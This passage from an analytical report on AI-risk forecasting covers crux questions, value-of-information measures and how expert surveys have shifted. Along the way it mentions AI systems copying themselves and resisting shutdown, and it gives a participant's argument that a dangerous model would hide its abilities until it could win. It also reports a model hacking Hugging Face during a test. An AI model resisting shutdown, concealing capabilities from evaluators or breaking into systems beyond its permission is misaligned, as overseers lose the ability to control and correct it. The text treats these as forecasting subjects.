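A question scores well if it has a reasonably likely answer that could change the estimate a lot. The logarithms give more weight to changes in low estimates, because the researchers thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CruxBench* that VOI defined this way also equals how much the answer should reduce a person's uncertainty on average.

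Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it does. She must then lower it to 15.7% if it does not. For her, the question has a value of information (VOI) of 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum.

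That maximum depends on where a person starts. It is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report each score as a share of the person's own maximum. The best question scored 5.3% on this measure for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. For example, a question would score about 5% for someone at 25% if it had a 20% chance of a yes, and a yes would lower their estimate to about 6% while a no would raise it to about 30%.

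### One pair's disagreement, step by step

A question can teach two people a great deal without bringing them together. The value of discrimination (VOD) is the amount by which their disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. A negative VOD means that it should grow. The study measures disagreement between two estimates *a* and *b* by adding the divergence in each direction, which simplifies to:

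D(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × (log-odds of *a* − log-odds of *b*)

The measure therefore combines the gap in probability with the gap in log-odds. The formula for VOD is:

VOD = D now − [*w* × D after a yes + (1 − *w*) × D after a no]

The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. The researchers calculate it by multiplying the two people's odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability.

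The question with the highest median VOD was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. This question or a quicker version of it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

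The researchers illustrate it with the median pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which makes *w* 22.17%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
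| Weighted average of yes and no | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

D falls from 0.493 to 0.466, a published reduction of 5.35%. The study also reports that the two will disagree by 21.48 points on average, a reduction of 1.2, but the table gives 21.7, a reduction of about 1.0. The published 21.48 equals the original 22.7 points less 5.35%, so the researchers seem to have applied a percentage from the logarithmic measure to the gap in points. The difference is too small to affect their conclusion.

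Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, would expect different amounts of narrowing. Weighted by Yael's probability of a yes, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because her average future estimate must equal her present one if her probabilities are coherent, and Blake's estimate hardly moves. Weighted by Blake's lower probability, the average gap is 20.9 points and D falls by almost 10%, because he expects Yael to become less worried. The published 5.35% is a compromise between these two results.

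When the sceptic would barely move, a question should therefore narrow the gap on average if the concerned person gives bad news a higher probability than the sceptic does, and widen it if they give bad news a lower one. Flint, a sceptic, gave the same dangerous capabilities a 1% chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave them 55%. The expected reduction in the gap between them is about 23%.

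### Questions that would teach them little

The table gives median scores for some of the questions. The VOI columns show scores as a share of each person's maximum, and the last column shows how much of a typical pair's disagreement the answer to each question should remove.

| Question | VOI, concerned | VOI, sceptics | Expected narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
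| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month | 0.06% | 0% | 1.43% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 0.20% | 0% | 0.74% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| AI alone writes published review articles and top-ten apps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
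| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 0.48% | 0% | −1.01% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 0.29% | 0% | −1.64% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 listed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |

The median person in each group would learn nothing about AI risk from 4% economic growth in the US or from successful apps written by AI, though both are commonly discussed measures of progress. Many participants saw little connection between growth of that size and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

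A measurement can score low even when its subject is central to the dispute. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all seek power and resources. Yet the median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate if four peer-reviewed papers showed models doing this in different fields. A finding that people already expect will not change their estimates, and Ume, a concerned participant, thought such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

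The ranking is also uncertain. The researchers tested it by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the original participants and recalculating the scores. Explosive growth stayed at or near the top for the concerned group, but most of the order among the sceptics' questions was noise. Even the sceptics' top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, scored higher than each of the others in only about 75% of the samples.

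### Trust in one's own side

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, each group would learn most from its own peers changing their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Gus, one of the sceptics, wrote that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that his response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

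The sceptics' question was whether the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, answering again in 2030, would give a median risk estimate of at least 5%. If they did, the sceptics' own median estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1%. The result would also inform the concerned group a little, so the two groups did not distrust each other equally.

Learning whether alignment researchers have become less worried could widen the gap between Riley and Claire, a sceptic. Riley's estimate starts at 30%, and would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire's would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley thinks there is a 20% chance that the researchers will become less worried, and Claire thinks there is a 1% chance, so the calculation puts most weight on the outcome that raises Riley's estimate. Their disagreement should therefore grow by about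 10%.

The policy question follows the same pattern. It asked whether the US would adopt at least four ideas from a list by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Everyone in the concerned group would have been less worried if it did. That group's median estimate of the chance of adoption was 65%, while the sceptics' was 15%.

### Explosive growth as good or bad news

The question about world output growing by more than 15% in a year had by far the highest value of information (VOI) for the concerned group. Their median estimate of the chance of such growth by 2070 was 43%, against 2% for the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower estimate than any concerned participant. If such growth occurred, ten participants would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged.

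Both groups were divided. Among the concerned, five would raise their estimates and six would lower them. Among the sceptics, five would raise theirs, two would lower them and four saw no connection.

Vincent and Stella are both in the concerned group, but explosive growth could leave their estimates far apart. Vincent's answers imply a starting estimate of about 30%, and Stella's about 10%. After explosive growth, Vincent would be at 60% and Stella at 1%. Without it, Stella would be the more worried of the two, at about 20% compared with about 14% for Vincent.

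Vincent thought that AI able to transform an economy would have much in common with AI able to destroy the world. Stella noticed that the rules exclude output from AI that people do not control. A yes answer would therefore mean that people had already learned to control very powerful systems, and Stella found it hard to see how a catastrophe would follow. Both responses can be rational, but because they are opposite, economic growth is a poor test of who is right.

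### Where the questions stand in late 2026

Most of the deadlines are four years away, but events already bear on some of the questions. The next table gives the groups' 2023 median forecasts for four of them. In the last two columns, the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe comes first and the sceptics' second.

| Question | Chance of a yes, concerned | Chance of a yes, sceptics | Estimates after a yes | Estimates after a no |
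|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 20%; 0.12% | 23.75%; 0.10% |
| 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25%; 0.12% | 16%; 0.12% |
| AI beats superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26%; 0.20% | 21%; 0.10% |
| Three dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25%; 1.0% | 22.78%; 0.10% |

These medians are hard to compare because the figures in one row may come from different people. Participants also changed their starting estimates during the study, so the same person may have reported a different baseline from one question to the next, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the study's data and code. A small difference between two cells may therefore not reflect how anyone would respond to the answer.

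**Mathematics.** The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an open Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is on both lists. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The question's rules allow human guidance if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the proof.

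If the answer was yes, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, the same as their final estimates in the study. Both groups therefore expected to remain about 20 percentage points apart even after AI made one of the most famous achievements in mathematics. The sceptics had also thought the achievement twice as likely as the concerned group did. Someone who already expected AI to solve such problems and people to stay in control has little reason to change their mind when AI solves one.

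Participants spent only about ten minutes on this question, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would react today. The question also covered a solution at any time before 2030. A solution that arrived three years early might give them better evidence about the speed of progress, especially if it came alongside many other advances.

Quick answers can be unstable. The researchers asked twice about a pair of AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. In the longer version, one participant gave 90% and another 6%.

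**Coding.** Alpöge and Claude's proof is also computer code. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a later version had 76,000, still far more than the 10,000 in the coding question. But Lean's checker rejects any faulty step, and most software has no complete specification to check it against, so the proof does not settle whether AI can reliably write long programs without bugs. The answer would do little to narrow the gap between the two sides, since a yes would leave their medians at 25% and 0.12%. A no would lower the concerned group's median to 16%, but progress since 2023 makes that answer seem less likely.

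**Forecasting.** Alexander reported that AI systems are strong on traditional forecasting questions, which points towards a yes. However, the formal test is a set of 100 questions in 2030, half of which lack the long records needed to calculate a base rate. A yes would double the sceptics' median to 0.20% and raise the concerned group's to 26%. The medians would then be slightly closer in log-odds but slightly further apart in percentage points.

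**Dangerous capabilities.** For the answer to this question to be yes, an evaluator would have to find that a model can copy itself, gather what it needs to keep running and resist attempts to switch it off, all in the real world or a close simulation of it. The July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face during a test is relevant but not enough, because breaking into another company's systems does not by itself show all three abilities.

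A yes to the most promising question in the study could come on any day before the end of 2030, but a clear no has to wait until the deadline. Only a no would bring Blake and Yael closer, so the question cannot yet narrow the gap between them, though Yael might gradually become a little less worried as the years pass without a yes.

The group medians give more reason to expect that a yes answer would narrow the gap. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which would reduce the ratio between the groups' odds from 333 to about 33. The medians would still be 24 percentage points apart. An appendix to the study gives a smaller rise for the median sceptic, to 0.25%, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

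The question about alignment researchers is also still open, but Christiano and Soares both sounded very worried in their 2026 talks. If neither says by 2030 that his estimate has halved, the answer can be yes only if all three of the others do. Someone who follows these researchers as Riley does would then probably become more worried, but most of the sceptics would not respond.

### Different events behind the same question

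Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations about AI affect what they imagine when they read a question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might read "Will an AI resist being shut down?" and picture a system that fights off powerful governments. Someone without that expectation might picture a harmless program that technically fits the wording. They would then appear to disagree about what the evidence means, even though they might respond to the same real event in the same way.

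Two sceptics' explanations of their forecasts on the dangerous-capabilities question support this idea. Blake gave a fairly high chance of a yes partly because evaluators might be able to pressure a model into the behaviour during a test. If the question had asked about a model doing these things unprompted in the real world, Blake's probability would have been "far, far lower". Ash could imagine a model meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". So it is not surprising that a yes would raise Blake's estimate of catastrophe only from 0.20% to 0.22%.

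Kim, also a sceptic, imagined a much more frightening finding, an AI virus that pursued a hidden goal and that nobody could detect or hunt down. Kim gave this only a 0.1% chance, but would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.02% to 5% in response.

Ume, who started at 60%, drew the opposite conclusion. Ume doubted that anyone would dare to test such abilities in an open setting, and thought that a dangerous system clever enough to have them would be foolish to display them before it could win. If a model did demonstrate them and nothing terrible followed, Ume would conclude that it was probably safe and lower the estimate to 3%, ending up less worried than Kim, the sceptic.

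Ume's argument assumes that the demonstration was voluntary, or at least that a dangerous system could hide what it can do. If evaluators could reliably expose abilities a model was trying to hide, the same finding would be much less reassuring. A question that specified how the evidence was obtained might separate these cases. The study's rules require realistic conditions but let the evaluator set the standard of proof.

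Questions about policy have a similar problem. A participant might consider only what a new law would do, or might also ask what must have happened for governments to pass it. A law that reduces risk could still be a bad sign if lawmakers passed it after a frightening accident. Participants' comments suggest that most considered both, so their answers do not show whether they thought the law itself would help.

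Real events can be just as ambiguous. Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The Hugging Face incident might count as such behaviour, though LeCun's objection that such agents were only doing as they were asked applies here too. People who disagree about whether a model acted on its own initiative will also disagree about whether the incident met this condition, even if they accept every technical detail.

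Better wording can reduce this kind of confusion, though Rosenberg and colleagues do not think it can remove all of it. Adding detail to a question also makes the event it describes less likely, and a question is of little use when everyone can predict its answer.

### The search for better questions

The researchers had hoped to find stronger cruxes and invited readers to suggest some. They say strong cruxes may be rare because two people would probably already disagree less if a single question could remove most of their disagreement. One of their own examples is an exception. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not. They differ only on the chance of that transformation, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove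 99% of their disagreement.

Such a question exists only when two people agree on what its answer would mean. The mathematics question failed because the two sides did not differ much, in ways relevant to catastrophe, about what the result would mean or how likely it was. The growth question failed because even people on the same side disagreed about what its answer would mean.

A question can also have a low VOI because one side considers the event very unlikely. The researchers therefore recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probability of each event. The median score for the dangerous-capabilities question rose about 120-fold, which moved the question from eighth to second place. If the concerned group is right about how likely the finding is, the sceptics will learn far more from this question than they expect. That makes it a good subject for a bet, even though its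 ordinary VOI for the sceptics is tiny.

Language models might help with the search by proposing far more questions than 22 people can. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a platform where people bet on events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question that should have an answer within a 30-day window. A separate AI system determined when the answer arrived, and the researchers measured how far the betting price moved from the day before to the day after. Proposals too vague to have a clear answer scored zero.

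In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), more capable models proposed more informative questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between the score and general capability. But even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked the moment at random. The best score was 0.016 bits, and the baseline scored 0.007. If every market started at 50%, those scores would correspond to typical moves to about 57% and 55%. The tested models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

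This method would be hard to apply to existential risk. A market price gives one combined belief, so it can measure VOI but not whether two groups would move closer together. The method also relies on prices that move within days and on ultimate questions that resolve soon. Dai and colleagues could check that the better models' cruxes helped other forecasters predict the final outcome, but nobody can make that check for a catastrophe by 2100.

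Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times, then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the cruxes, meaning the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. The events were 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The models had also named likely cruxes in advance, but their predictions matched the actual cruxes less often than a random shuffle would have.

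For one basketball game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on, among other things, how often a team had forced turnovers in an earlier game. The model had read all the scouting reports on which the forecasts drew, so missing information cannot explain the failure. Studying a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but it still missed many cruxes.

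If people resemble the models that Reber and colleagues studied, asking forecasters to name their cruxes may be a poor way to find them. The participants in 2023 mostly proposed questions first and gave conditional estimates afterwards. Researchers could instead compare the written explanations of sceptical and concerned forecasters in pairs and extract the factual claims on which they differ. They could also use the written explanations from the 2022 tournament. This approach would need its own test, because Reber and colleagues studied variation within one model, most of their models were small, and people who disagree may differ in ways that repeated runs of a model do not.

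## How risk estimates have moved since 2022

Since 2022, researchers have asked experts some of the same questions about AI more than once, so it is possible to check whether the answers drew closer as AI systems and the tests of them improved. This section distinguishes three kinds of forecast. A capability forecast is about what AI will be able to do, such as its score on a benchmark next year. A timing forecast gives a date for some general level of AI, such as machines that can do every job. A catastrophe estimate gives the probability of a defined harm.

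Expected dates for AI milestones have moved much earlier since 2022, and experts and superforecasters now disagree less about how much AI will change society. There is no good evidence yet that they also disagree less about the risk of catastrophe.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey, and its subtitle calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that forecast dates for advanced AI have moved earlier again. But those dates can change a lot while estimates of catastrophe stay the same, as happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

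The table draws mainly on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2016 figure for extremely bad effects comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
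| Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Explosive technological progress two years after that, median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Its long-run effect is extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, median | – | 5% | 5% |
| Width of the middle half of those answers | – | 19 points | 19 points |
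| Mean of those answers | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. In those 14 months, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved by only one year on average, with 11 moving later, and the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or disempowerment did not change.

One reason may be that the extinction question has no deadline. A researcher who had always expected such machines to arrive eventually could move the date 13 years earlier without changing their estimate of catastrophe, unless they thought less time to prepare made the danger worse. The survey could also have missed a modest change, because only 149 people answered this question in 2022. The results are consistent with the true average having risen by about four percentage points or fallen by about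 three.

The spread of answers did not shrink in percentage points, and the published figures are not detailed enough to tell whether it shrank in log-odds. The middle half of the answers covered 19 points in both years. With a median of 5%, the lower end of that range must be between 0% and 5%. The odds at the two ends differ by a factor of about 25 if the range is 1% to 20%, but by a factor of about 236 if it is 0.1% to 19.1%. The range could have shifted from one of these to the other between the surveys without changing the published figures.

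Each round also drew a new sample, so nobody can tell whether individuals changed their minds. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on opinion. About 15% of the people they contacted took part.

Some AI researchers think the surveys lean towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their objections to how the questions were framed and to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The dispute matters more for the level of the estimates than for the trend, because a constant bias would not create or hide a change between survey rounds.

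### A panel that keeps its members

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and published its first results that November. The institute asks the same experts a new set of questions about once a month and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants explain their forecasts, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

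The experts disagreed widely from the start, even about capability. When asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which met that description 14 years before the deadline. An expert at 81% had considered this outcome 2.7 times as likely as an expert at 30% had, a real but modest success for those who expected fast progress in mathematics.

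Murphy and colleagues also measured how much each source contributed to the variation in forecasts. Uncertainty within individual forecasts accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%, so about half would have remained even if every expert had given the same central forecast. Tracking this split from year to year would be a good test of whether experts are converging on quantities such as electricity use. The test does not cover questions that ask for a single probability, as questions about catastrophe usually do.

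LEAP's four types of expert gave similar forecasts on average, which seems to conflict with *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). That paper reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier AI companies, although 20 of the 25 regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. LEAP's industry average could easily hide such a divide, because only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of the divide.

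### The first repeated question

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave for the first time. Participants assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table gives the average level each group expected, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

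| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level because both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters moved further. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Those averages hide considerable changes in individual forecasts. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Group averages can converge while the members of each group disagree with one another as much as before. The scale also measures how much AI will matter, whether for good or ill, so a technology that cured most diseases could rank as high as one that killed most people.

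Superforecasters now expect advanced AI slightly sooner than experts do. The panel asked when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. For artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. Some of that reversal may be a real change of mind, but the two studies defined the technology differently and recruited different experts.

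Even forecasts for a few months ahead soon went out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human about 1.5 hours. The three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

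People can agree on when AI will pass a test but disagree about what passing it would show. An earlier wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy, and the superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them thought this would mean little, because the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024 and developers can enter many systems until one beats it by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in this argument, but the objections come from the participants' own written reasons.

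### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked participants for the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts.

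| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimate by five for the two later dates and by more than 12 for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that it would add to the danger by giving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become large enough to count, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The same dispute about severity and society's response divided Carlsmith's reviewers.

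The 2022 tournament used the same death threshold. Its AI experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and its superforecasters at 2.13%. LEAP's similar figures of 10% and 2% come from one group making two different assumptions, so they don't show whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has closed.

To combine LEAP's conditional estimates into an overall one, a reader needs to know how likely the experts think each scenario is. A figure the panel published in November 2025 measures something else, although it initially appeared to provide this information.

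### The 23% that was not a probability

The first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to a "rapid" scenario. Critics on an online forum noticed that the survey had instead asked participants to forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, sets out the problem in full.

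Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The share that the expert should forecast is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

Under the same assumptions, an expert who forecast a share of 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. An expert with full confidence in the panel would think it 23% likely. The forecast alone does not show which kind of expert gave it.

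The researchers corrected the paper, which now presents the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". They defended asking about the panel's vote because they can score that forecast in 2030, even if people still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. Karger also said that the error did not greatly affect the paper's main findings. Both points are fair, but titotal suspects that many participants answered the simpler question they thought they had read, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. If the researchers ask directly for the probability of rapid progress in a later wave and get 10% or 40%, the difference from 23% will not show that anyone changed their mind.

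### Other ways that wording can imitate or hide movement

In the AI Impacts surveys, answers to two questions about similar outcomes moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The average probability that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, while the average for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that researchers had become less worried. For the first question, respondents had to divide 100% among several good and bad outcomes, which may have lowered the average for the worst one.

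Specifying a cause in a survey question can raise estimates when it should lower them. Human inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so those outcomes cannot be more likely through it than through all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for the question about loss of control was 10% in both years, twice the median for the broader question. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but a survey that switched versions would still seem to show risk estimates doubling or halving. Asking only about extinction should also lower estimates, because people can permanently lose power and survive.

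Questions about timing are just as sensitive. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for probabilities at fixed years and the other half for years at fixed probabilities. The first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. When the survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. The 13-year shift since 2022 is smaller than either effect, but it is probably real. AI Impacts combined the two formats in the same way each time, and even the date from the fixed-years group was earlier than the combined forecast of 2022.

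The format of the number can matter most of all. When the tournament's organisers showed members of the public the odds of some rare events, the median estimate of extinction by AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million. A survey that switched from percentages to a "1 in X" format with such examples could therefore show a sharp fall in estimates even if respondents had learned nothing new about AI. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might be less easily swayed, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Percentages can also hide changes, because someone whose estimate quadruples from one in 1,000 to one in 250 might round both to 0%.

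A change in who answers can look like a change of opinion. Kestin and Soares report that the audience at the Harvard talk, answering an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question, gave a median in the 40–60% range before the talk. On a chart, that would look like a tenfold rise from the researchers' 5% in 2023, in little more than two years. Most of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend, though the audience's question also assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

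*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. Opinion may well have hardened, but the two results are hard to compare because preferring a slower pace is not quite the same as wanting to slow or stop the most advanced projects.

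The word "catastrophic" covers very different harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause "catastrophic outcomes". LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow. The 272 experts presumably had in mind harms less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

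### Accurate benchmark forecasts and different timelines

People can forecast benchmarks equally well and still disagree about when AI will transform the world. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. One of these was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where they predicted 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, the collection of hacking puzzles, was 20 points too low. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later, so the year's scores gave little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

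Forecasts of risk and real-world effects were less reliable. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, so they were not typical forecasters.

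Epoch AI suggests that people with longer timelines may expect the same scores as people with shorter timelines do, but doubt how much the scores show about progress towards transformative AI. It sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier written that models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel wrote that he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Superintelligence had seemed to him most of a decade away or more, but he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave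 a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Both had seen the same results in mathematics. Their statements are weak evidence of what experts in general think, because a dramatic change of mind attracts more attention than a small change or none. They are also forecasts of timing, and a person could expect superintelligence by 2030 and still think it likely to be safe.

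In their 2025 statement of common ground, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" supported some of the same policies but still disagreed about how much of AI research machines can take over. A single statement cannot show whether the two sides had moved closer, because they may have agreed on those policies all along.

### What a fair test of convergence needs

A fair test would ask the same people the same question at least twice, far enough apart for capabilities to have changed. It would report the spread of their answers in both percentage points and log-odds, because the spread can widen on one measure and narrow on the other. Suppose a sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1% to 1% and a concerned expert's rises from 20% to 30%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 29, but the ratio of their odds falls from about 250 to 42.

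The table compares the main repeated studies with this standard.

| Study | Same people | About catastrophe | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 to 2023 | No | Yes | None in points, unclear in log-odds |
| LEAP, impact by 2040 | Yes | No | Gap between experts and superforecasters halved |
| LEAP, catastrophe | Asked once | Yes | No trend yet |
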